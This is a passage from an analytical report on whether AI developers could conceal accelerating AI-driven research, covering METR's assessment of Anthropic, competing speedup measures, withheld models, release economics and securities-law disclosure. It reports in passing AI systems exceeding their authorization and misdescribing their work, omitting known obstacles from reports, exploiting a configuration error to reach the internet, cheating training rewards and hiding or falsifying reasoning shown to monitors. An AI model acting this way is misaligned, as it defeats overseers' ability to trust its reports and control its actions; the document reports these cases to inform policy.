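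METR said the true acceleration could be higher than estimated because some growth rates had risen again recently and because AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR also said it could be lower because AECI favors tasks whose answers are easy to check. A model that doubles its rate of improvement on programming problems with a known answer may be improving more slowly at deciding which research to pursue.

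### How much of the speedup comes from AI

After ruling out faster growth in training compute, METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

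The total speedup in a company's research over time is different from the speedup due to AI. If a company's research speed has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its speed without AI would be 1.2 times the old speed. AI therefore makes its research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. The company could say that AI had not yet doubled its speed while an outside evaluator said that its speed had doubled, and both would be telling the truth. The calculation is rough because AI already gave some help in the earlier period.

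The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much. Suppose a researcher spends two days programming an experiment and then waits five days for it to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the whole job takes a little over five days instead of seven, so it is only about 35% faster. The researcher can run other experiments while waiting, but only if there is compute for them.

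Critics had raised the same problem with earlier surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence because of its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked exactly which questions Anthropic had put to staff in a later survey and how long they had spent answering. It also wanted Anthropic to state its own view of the speedup in precisely defined terms.

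Controlled experiments avoid the problem of self-report, but they have become harder to run. METR has been testing how much AI speeds up software developers by randomly choosing the tasks for which they may use it. METR (2026) reported that the experiment was missing the tasks for which developers expected AI to help most, and some of the most active AI users. METR thought its estimate was therefore probably too low, and expected the problem to grow as the tools improved.

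Counts of code are more objective, but they measure the volume of code rather than the speed of research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in its baseline years, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed.

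The answer depends heavily on how much of research is coding. One standard economic model raises each input to an exponent that reflects its importance, then multiplies the results: output = code^s × other work^(1−s). If s is one-third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If s is one-fifth, the same increase in code multiplies output by about 1.5. The gain is smaller if the AI also writes longer code for the same job.

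### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

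Apart from the commercial reasons, McCandlish defended the cuts on safety grounds, arguing in a statement reported by ETV Bharat that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The argument has some force for a description of a new training method. It is weaker for a single figure, such as the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, because a rival could learn from it how fast Anthropic is moving but not how to match that pace. The rival might still infer that a large gain was possible and put more effort into finding it.

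The public can't check the 80% figure or METR's conclusion that it foresaw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that conclusion because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Before METR had reached any conclusion about how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of that division.

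### Why the published figures differ

Anthropic and others have published several measures of the company's research speed that range from 1.4 to 12, partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | A person's own work with and without AI |
| Lines of code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Volume of code now and in the baseline years |
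| Kwa's inference from code volume | More than 2 times | A researcher's output with and without coding agents |
| AECI growth, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | Growth since October 2025 and before |
| AECI growth, all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Growth since October 2025 and before |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup |
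| R&D Automation Index, August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI research work that Claude leads |

The figure in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is a lower bound, so it is consistent with METR's result.

Epoch AI's index of public models showed much less change. The leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or nearly 16 points a year. Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Both models came from OpenAI, so the comparison does not include Anthropic's progress. A company behind the leader can double its rate of progress and spend a year catching up without raising the leading score. Epoch AI also has no scores for unreleased models, and it uses different tests from Anthropic's.

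Anthropic tries to measure how much of its research its models do with its R&D Automation Index. According to the index, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from these data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

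The share of work done by AI does not translate directly into a speedup. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the company would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also assists with work that people lead. It could be smaller if AI takes over tasks that were not delaying other work or that nobody would have paid a person to do.

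Anthropic's August risk report shows why wording matters when a figure is close to a round number. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

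### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of internal measurement. Before a model learns to follow instructions or reason through problems, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts text that the company kept out of training:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

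N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI uses its own internal code as the test text.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
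| Level at which OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The probabilities in the last column are e^(−L), assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. They are geometric averages over all the tokens.

OpenAI's graph shows a steep acceleration in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. It thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

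METR's attribution for Anthropic was nearly the reverse, with most of the acceleration due to AI and none due to faster growth in training compute. The companies may differ, but so do the measures, since AECI measures finished models and perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI notes that training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. If AI has helped most with the later stages of training, OpenAI's graph would not show it. METR had access to Anthropic's data, whereas OpenAI made its attribution itself and published no independent check.

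Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks as a measure of speed, because a company can use the same test text for years, while benchmarks need replacing once models approach the maximum score. But it doesn't give a clear rate of progress. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows its value. If the floor is 0.6, the move from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the remaining error. If it is 0.3, the same move removed about a quarter. OpenAI expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a constant slope on its graph could hide an acceleration.

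OpenAI wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared metric and agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. That would require a way to compare results from companies that train on different data and test on different text. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures help competitors judge its progress, but published them because it considered shared safety standards more urgent. It did not describe the methods behind the improvement.

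### A rate that insiders struggle to measure

When Charles Reeves estimated the output of the Soviet enrichment plant in the Urals, the plant's managers already knew the figure, because they could weigh the uranium. The leaders of past weapons programs were very unsure whether a design would work or when it would be ready, but they could count what their factories had produced, and a spy could have learned the amount by stealing the production records.

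Anthropic has no such record of its research speed. McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR's staff disagreed among themselves after 11 weeks with the internal data, and wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who stole all of it would know far more than the public, especially about unreleased models, but would still have to decide which tests to trust and which earlier rate to compare against.

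A company in this position can understate its speed without lying. If reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, it can publish a figure near the bottom and defend every step of the calculation. It can also fail to notice an acceleration for some months because it has too few models to establish a new trend, and outsiders will learn of it even later.

The uncertainty matters most for modest speedups. If a company were improving its models twice as fast as before, an error of the size METR found could make it look like almost no change. If the true speedup were tenfold, the same proportional error would still leave an apparent speedup of nearly six times, which the company's own researchers could hardly miss.

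## Pressure to release products

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project and was its only customer, so the project could spend money for three years without showing outsiders what it was making. An AI company has to sell products to pay for the chips that train its next model. Customers pay for a model because they find it better than the alternatives, and they test it as soon as they get it, so every release shows rivals and governments roughly how advanced the company's models are. In its strongest form, this argument implies that a company could hide a speedup only by giving up the revenue that funds it.

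To compete, a company only has to sell a model that customers prefer to what its rivals offer. It can keep selling an older model while its own researchers use a better one, so pressure to release products doesn't rule out concealment.

### When withholding pays

Releasing a new model brings in revenue and users, whose feedback exposes faults that testers missed. It also helps with hiring, because researchers can see how good the company's work is. But rivals can train their own models on the released model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for its latest release, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. People may also misuse the model, and conspicuous misuse may lead to regulation. Serving customers also takes compute that the company could use for research.

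Withholding pays when

v × c + L > R

R is what the company gains by releasing the new model instead of continuing to sell the old one, and L is what it expects to lose through copying, misuse and regulation. Serving the new model takes c extra units of compute, each worth v in research.

Suppose releasing a model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, tie up 40,000 more chips and cause $0.4 billion in expected losses. If each chip is worth $20,000 a year in research, withholding the model is worth $1.2 billion ($0.8 billion in research plus $0.4 billion in avoided losses), so the company should release it. AI acceleration raises a chip's research value because the same chips can now run models that do research. If that value doubles to $40,000, releasing and withholding are worth the same, and above that the company does better by withholding the model.

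Some evidence suggests that v is rising. Todd cites an internal survey in which one of 18 Anthropic researchers thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. None of them had thought this possible for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the staff.

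Even with a higher v, releasing the model can be the better choice, because the company can buy chips with the revenue. If chips rent for $20,000 a year, the $2 billion from the release would pay for 100,000 of them, two and a half times as many as the release ties up. The company should then release the model and spend the money on research. Acceleration favors withholding mainly when chips or the power to run them are so scarce that extra revenue can't buy more compute. The new model may also need fewer chips to run than the old one, in which case c is negative and a release frees chips for research.

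### The record of withheld models

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. It said it had spent much of that time making the model safer. In the meantime it launched ChatGPT, which gained users extremely quickly but ran on a weaker model, so outsiders could learn very little from it about the company's best model. No rival then sold anything comparable, so OpenAI lost few customers by waiting.

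Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not hide the model. The company said it was too powerful for public release because of cybersecurity risks, and gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. It also published the model's test scores. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had already reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials about the model.

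Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asks whether warnings that a model is too dangerous to sell are mostly marketing, or a cover for a lack of compute to serve the public. Both are possible, since such warnings make a model sound impressive, and 50 partners need far less compute than millions of users. Fear of copying is a less likely motive, because Google and Microsoft build their own AI models and Anthropic gave both companies access. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the model, so officials took the danger seriously, but that doesn't show how much the danger influenced Anthropic's decision.

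OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are safety problems, but they also make the product worse, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes the result.

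The delay hurt OpenAI's competitive position, as Sina's *OpenAI推迟模型发布 凸显人工智能安全的竞争成本* (2026) emphasizes, but it was short. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the earlier model was due and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. In documentation quoted by Zvi, OpenAI acknowledges that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but OpenAI was still willing to sell a model with a related fault, so it seems to have weighed the fault against the disadvantages of waiting longer.

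Stopping training is better evidence of a safety motive than stopping a release. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would keep its models private and continue training them. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). The pause slowed OpenAI's research, which commercial secrecy can't explain. Anthropic delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security, but better security also protects the model from theft, so the delay could have served either motive.

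The reasons for keeping models internal are least clear for the three that METR found at Anthropic and calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Models 3 and 4, which finished training between August and October according to The Indian Express, could still have been in ordinary testing when METR published, since GPT-4 took seven months. Testing is a less convincing explanation for Model 2, which was ready in July, before Anthropic released several other models. In a statement that ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish explained why Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report but not why it had kept the models internal.

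METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, before Claude went on general sale, so Anthropic has long withheld models, and doing so is not in itself a sign of acceleration. METR's code names for all these models differ from Anthropic's internal ones. If the company later releases one under a product name, outsiders may not be able to tell which model it was or how long the company had been using it.

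### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which made the broadest claim so far about withheld models. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

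The sources gave safety reasons, saying that the models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Those employees, at least, see strong commercial pressure to release products.

Neither company denied in its published reply that the models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company has announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT on 23 November, the day before the Axios report.

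Axios's sources were anonymous, and the many articles that followed mostly repeat its report. METR's findings support the claim about Anthropic, and published mathematical results support the claim that OpenAI has a strong unreleased model. But Axios gave no test scores or training dates for the models described as "far more powerful." The report therefore gives outsiders good reason to believe there is a gap between internal and public models, but no way to calculate its size or how fast it is growing.

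### Results from models that nobody else can use

Companies publicize some of what their unreleased models do. In November, an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities around Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the proof. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

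A company that wants credit for a model without releasing it can publish a proof the model found, which mathematicians can check without access to the model. This attracts attention and perhaps recruits, but gives rivals no model to distill. The company gains part of R while avoiding most of L and most of the compute needed to serve customers.

Such a result shows that a model, with some amount of human help and compute, could solve a particular problem by a particular date. This sets a minimum for the company's capability, but outsiders can't tell from it when the company first had a model that could solve the problem. Suppose a company finishes a model in July. The model solves one hard problem in September and a harder one in November, because the second needed more computing time. An outsider who treats the two announcements as dated test scores will see rapid progress, although the company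 has trained nothing new since July. The company could also train three better models in those months and publish results only from the July model.

The amount of compute that AI companies use with their own models also makes those models harder for outsiders to judge. Zvi quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who put it at "like 10,000x" what the public uses. The figure is only a rough guess, but it means that an impressive result may come from a better model or from running a familiar one with much more compute. Customers who test a released model may also not see everything the company can do with it.

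Even a published score with a known date may not be enough to determine the rate of progress. Mythos Preview had both, and Anthropic estimated the speedup in progress by fitting one line to its models' scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that placing the change in slope at Claude Opus 4.5 implied that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, while placing it at Opus 4.6 implied a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The higher figure depends mainly on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is too short a period for a reliable rate.

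Accidents can also expose unreleased models. Some took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had to explain publicly what had happened. Outsiders again learned about the models' hacking skill but nothing precise about the speed of research.

### How much rivals force into the open

When a rival releases a better model, customers start to leave, so R rises and withholding becomes more expensive. In December 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 ahead of GPT-5 on key benchmarks, OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red". According to *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI shelved work on advertising and shopping agents and moved staff to ChatGPT. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the same competitive pressure on companies that want to slow down for safety reasons, since any company that slows down alone risks falling behind.

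But a rival's release only forces a company to match what customers can buy elsewhere. If company A doubles its rate of progress and company B does not, A can keep its customers by releasing models slightly better than B's, and the public will see both companies improving at the old rate. A's hold-back time then grows by half a month every month, as in the earlier example. If A starts with no delay, its hold-back time will reach seven months after 14 months of hidden acceleration, which is as long as OpenAI held GPT-4.

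If company A and its rival B both double their rate of progress and B releases its models promptly, A has to release faster or lose business, and the public sees the speedup. Competition is therefore much more likely to expose an acceleration that rivals share than one confined to a single company. It is also less likely to expose an acceleration if several leading companies hold back models at once, as Axios's sources suggest Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. Companies can do this without an agreement, because each faces less pressure to release while the others wait.

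Commercial pressure makes long concealment expensive. After a year of secretly progressing at twice the ordinary pace, company A's best model is a full year of ordinary progress ahead of anything company B sells, and A could take many of B's customers by releasing it. The income that A gives up grows every month. A would keep refusing that income for several years only if it valued its research compute very highly or feared the consequences of release.

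A company that conceals its strongest models might still earn some revenue from them. According to Business Today's summary of the Axios report, one option under discussion is to offer limited access to the strongest models through business, scientific and mathematical products. A company could then sell a proof or the design of a new material without letting customers put their own test questions to the model. Outsiders would lose the regular test scores that make a commercial developer easier to follow than a weapons laboratory.

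For now, both companies sell general-purpose models and update them often, so a gap of several years would be hard to sustain. A gap of six months to a year looks commercially feasible if a company's rivals are no faster than before, and that is enough to hide a doubling for one to two years from anyone who sees only the company's products.

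## Hidden appropriations and private investors

The governments that built the first nuclear weapons used public money and let very few people ask what it was for. A private AI company gets its money from investors, lenders, suppliers who extend long contracts, and customers. They all ask questions before they commit, which makes the size of the spending hard to hide, but they seldom ask how fast the research is going.

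### How governments hid their spending

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. Roosevelt's discretionary funds covered only the early work. After that, the War Department took the money from broad headings in the Army's budget, such as "Expediting Production". Congress had approved the money under those headings without knowing it would fund a bomb.

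In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee that looked for waste in war contracts, asked Secretary of War Henry Stimson about a huge plant in Washington State where the Manhattan Project planned to make plutonium. Stimson replied that only two or three people knew all about it and that he was one of them, and Truman dropped the inquiry. By 1944 the project needed too much money for Congress to approve without some explanation, so Stimson briefed the leaders of the House in February and a few senators in June. They got the money approved without telling their colleagues. The next year Representative Albert Engel threatened to challenge the spending in open debate. Stimson talked him out of it, and officials later showed him and four other members around the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

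Six British ministers agreed in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee kept the decision from most of his Cabinet. He left out Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, who had both objected to the cost of the nuclear program a few months earlier. The money went through the Ministry of Supply's budget. In May 1948 a minister told the House of Commons that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but he did not give the cost. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find that Labour had spent nearly £100 million without explaining it to Parliament.

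Chevaline was an upgrade to Britain's Polaris submarine missiles, meant to get their warheads past the defenses around Moscow. Three successive prime ministers paid for it out of general headings in the defense budget. Its estimated cost had risen from £175 million in the early 1970s to about £1 billion, partly through inflation, when Defence Secretary Francis Pym told the Commons about it in January 1980. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that it had never been able to examine the project, and the Ministry of Defence then began sending the committee a yearly statement on its major projects.

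In each case the legislature voted a large sum under a vague description, and a few officials could spend it without explaining the spending to anyone else. The secret project was also easier to hide because it was a small part of a very large budget. AI companies can't draw on a defense budget, but their spending on compute is somewhat vague in the same way, because the same chips can be used to serve customers or for research.

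### What funders learn

A young company usually raises money by selling shares, or notes that convert into shares, to a limited group of investors. It must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, on a short form that gives the amount raised but nothing about research. Investors can ask for more information before they pay. They typically get regular financial reports and perhaps a board seat, and they promise to keep what they learn confidential. Someone investing billions might insist on seeing an unreleased model, but the company can refuse and look for another investor. A round of this kind valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

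A cloud provider has to know how many chips the company wants, of what kind and for how long, but not what they will compute. The provider also has investors, and what it discloses to them can reveal the contract. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by the investment marketplace Augment, notes that Anthropic's largest known contract became public through the prospectus that SpaceX, a competitor, filed before its share offering. Anthropic had published no prospectus at that point, so staying private would not have kept the contract secret.

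Anthropic's IPO filing later gave the terms. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a commitment of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business. The agreement runs into 2029 and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic had also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) also lists commitments of about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

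Lenders ask about the company's revenue, contracts and other debts to judge whether it can repay them. The press can also reveal smaller commitments. According to Observer, Anthropic reached a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators in late September. The *Financial Times* reported the agreement on 8 November, but Reuters could not verify it.

| Source of money | Who gets information | What the company has to tell them | Does that include research speed? |
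|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment round | The SEC and the investors | The amount raised, plus whatever the investors negotiate | Only if an investor insists |
| Cloud contract | The provider | Chips, dates and payments | No |
| Loan | The lender | Accounts, other debts and ability to repay | No |
| Sales | Customers | Price and terms of the released product | No |
| Public share offering | Everyone | Audited accounts, major contracts, known trends and main risks | Only if the filing would be incomplete or misleading without it |

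Audited accounts give outsiders one useful clue, because American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development. Suppose a company spends $70 billion a year on compute, half of it on research. If it moves a fifth of the total from customers to research, its research compute costs rise from $35 billion to $49 billion, a 40% increase that investors can see. But the accounts don't change if the company keeps spending $35 billion and its AI systems make that research twice as productive.

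### What securities law requires

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, the document investors read before they buy. SEC staff check whether the disclosures are complete and clear, but they don't test the company's technology or judge whether the shares are a good investment.

The legal test is whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh how probable it is against how much it would matter. If a hidden speedup had a 10% chance of adding $500 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, the expected gain would be $50 billion, or more than 3% of the company's value. A doubling of research speed would almost certainly be material to a leading AI company.

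A company can still keep many material facts to itself. The general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers both private and public sales of securities. It prohibits knowing or reckless false statements and half-truths, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that silence alone doesn't violate it. The standard for a registration statement is stricter. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable even for an honest mistake if it misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that investors need to understand the rest. The rules require it to describe its main risks and any known trend that is reasonably likely to affect its results. A known doubling of research speed could well count as such a trend, though the company might satisfy the rule with a general description that gives no rate.

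The closest legal precedent concerns Texas Gulf Sulphur, which drilled into an exceptionally rich body of ore in Ontario in November 1963. The company kept the find secret for months while it bought the surrounding land, and several insiders bought its shares. As rumors spread in April 1964, the company issued a press release that played down the find, then announced a major discovery four days later. In 1968 a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a good business reason for its silence. But it held that the insiders had broken the law by trading on what they knew, and that a misleading press release could break it too. By the same reasoning, an AI company could stay silent about a new training method, but it could not publicly deny a speedup it knew about, and its staff could not trade on the secret.

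Investors also have less reason to sue over hidden good news. People who bought shares before Texas Gulf Sulphur announced its ore discovery made money. Those who sold before then missed the gain and could sue only if the company had misled them. If a hidden speedup later led to an accident or a shutdown ordered by the government, buyers would have losses to recover, so a company that expected such trouble would take a bigger legal risk by saying nothing in its prospectus.

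Trade secrets have fairly strong protection. A company must file its most important contracts, but it can black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. No rule requires it to explain how it trains a model. Estimates of research speed are matters of opinion, and an honest opinion is not automatically a false statement if it turns out wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. If its data were as ambiguous as what METR found at Anthropic, a company could probably defend even a low estimate, provided it explained how uncertain the figure was.

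### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that 980 million shares sold at $83 each, with about $79.4 billion going to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. Six business partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

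Anthropic kept the full scale of its commitments from the public for five months after submitting its first draft prospectus, but it had to reveal them before it could sell shares. It announced on 1 June that it had submitted the draft to the SEC confidentially, which American rules allow, and it filed publicly on 26 October. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing. An amendment on 2 November filled it in, with a total of $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. The table left out a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments because Anthropic had not committed to fixed amounts.

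The October filing also lacked third-quarter results, and some critics accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company more likely hadn't finished its accounts 26 days after the quarter ended, and National Law Review also considered this plausible. The figures appeared a week later. Investors spotted the gap immediately because everyone expects quarterly revenue in a prospectus. No rule requires a quarterly figure on research speed, so its absence doesn't stand out.

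Anthropic has written a good deal about AI-driven research. Mowshowitz reads its business plan as centered on "closing the loop", or using its models to build better ones, and reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. A company that raises money on this plan has a reason to advertise acceleration.

Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the 2 November amendment that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The second-quarter figure was eight times, though the baselines may differ. More code also doesn't mean proportionally faster research. Anthropic warned that its data on the pace of progress lag, so it might recognize a significant acceleration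 only after it had happened.

Anthropic's statement about speed changed within eight days. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the two amendments. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole.

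METR published its finding of a roughly twofold speedup on 5 November, between the two amendments, but the dates alone don't prove that the finding prompted the change. American law gives forecasts special protection from lawsuits, but not in initial public offerings, so Anthropic had a reason to be careful about what it claimed to expect. But it was also selling shares, and buyers may have taken the news as a sign of future profits. The statement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic believed in the speedup than of the speedup's exact size.

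The law would not have required most companies to disclose this much. Anthropic had a threshold to report only because it had written one into its own policy. But the statement gives no measured rate, and it refers to future models without saying which already exist. The prospectus also contains broader warnings about new models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged that models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that the company may discover some capabilities only after it has deployed a model. An AI company could include such warnings however fast its research was moving, so outsiders can't infer much from them.

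OpenAI has not published a comparable document. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had filed a draft by June, but that OpenAI's offering is now expected in 2027. Until OpenAI files publicly, SEC staff can read its prospectus but ordinary investors can't.

### Paying for secret research with weaker products

Having to raise money openly seems to be the main financial obstacle to secret AI research. A company could arguably get around it by using its best models for research while still selling its weaker ones, which are cheaper to run and need less protection from theft. If it needed more revenue, it could offer narrow products or limited access to industries that pay heavily for skilled thinking, such as quantitative finance, or enter those industries itself. Investors who already believe in AI would supply the rest.

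Nobody knows how much an extreme, self-reinforcing AI acceleration would cost. Rough extrapolations run from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion in the middle. Private companies have paid for projects in that middle range. The Gorgon gas project in Australia, for example, cost its owners about $54 billion.

Anthropic's accounts allow a more direct test. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. The share offering and the private placement bring that to about $237 billion before fees. In the third quarter, the company had revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, and an operating loss of $567 million. According to Observer, $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027.

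Suppose Anthropic stopped selling better models but kept all its compute. Its total operating costs in the third quarter ran at about $70 billion a year. Huxiu's figures imply that compute was a little under half of costs in the first half of the year. If that share held, other costs are now about $38 billion a year, and adding the $70.7 billion in commitments gives about $109 billion.

| Revenue during concealment | Revenue per year | Shortfall per year | Shortfall over two years |
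|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | $68 billion | $41 billion | $82 billion |
| Falls by half | $34 billion | $75 billion | $150 billion |
| Falls to zero | None | $109 billion | $218 billion |

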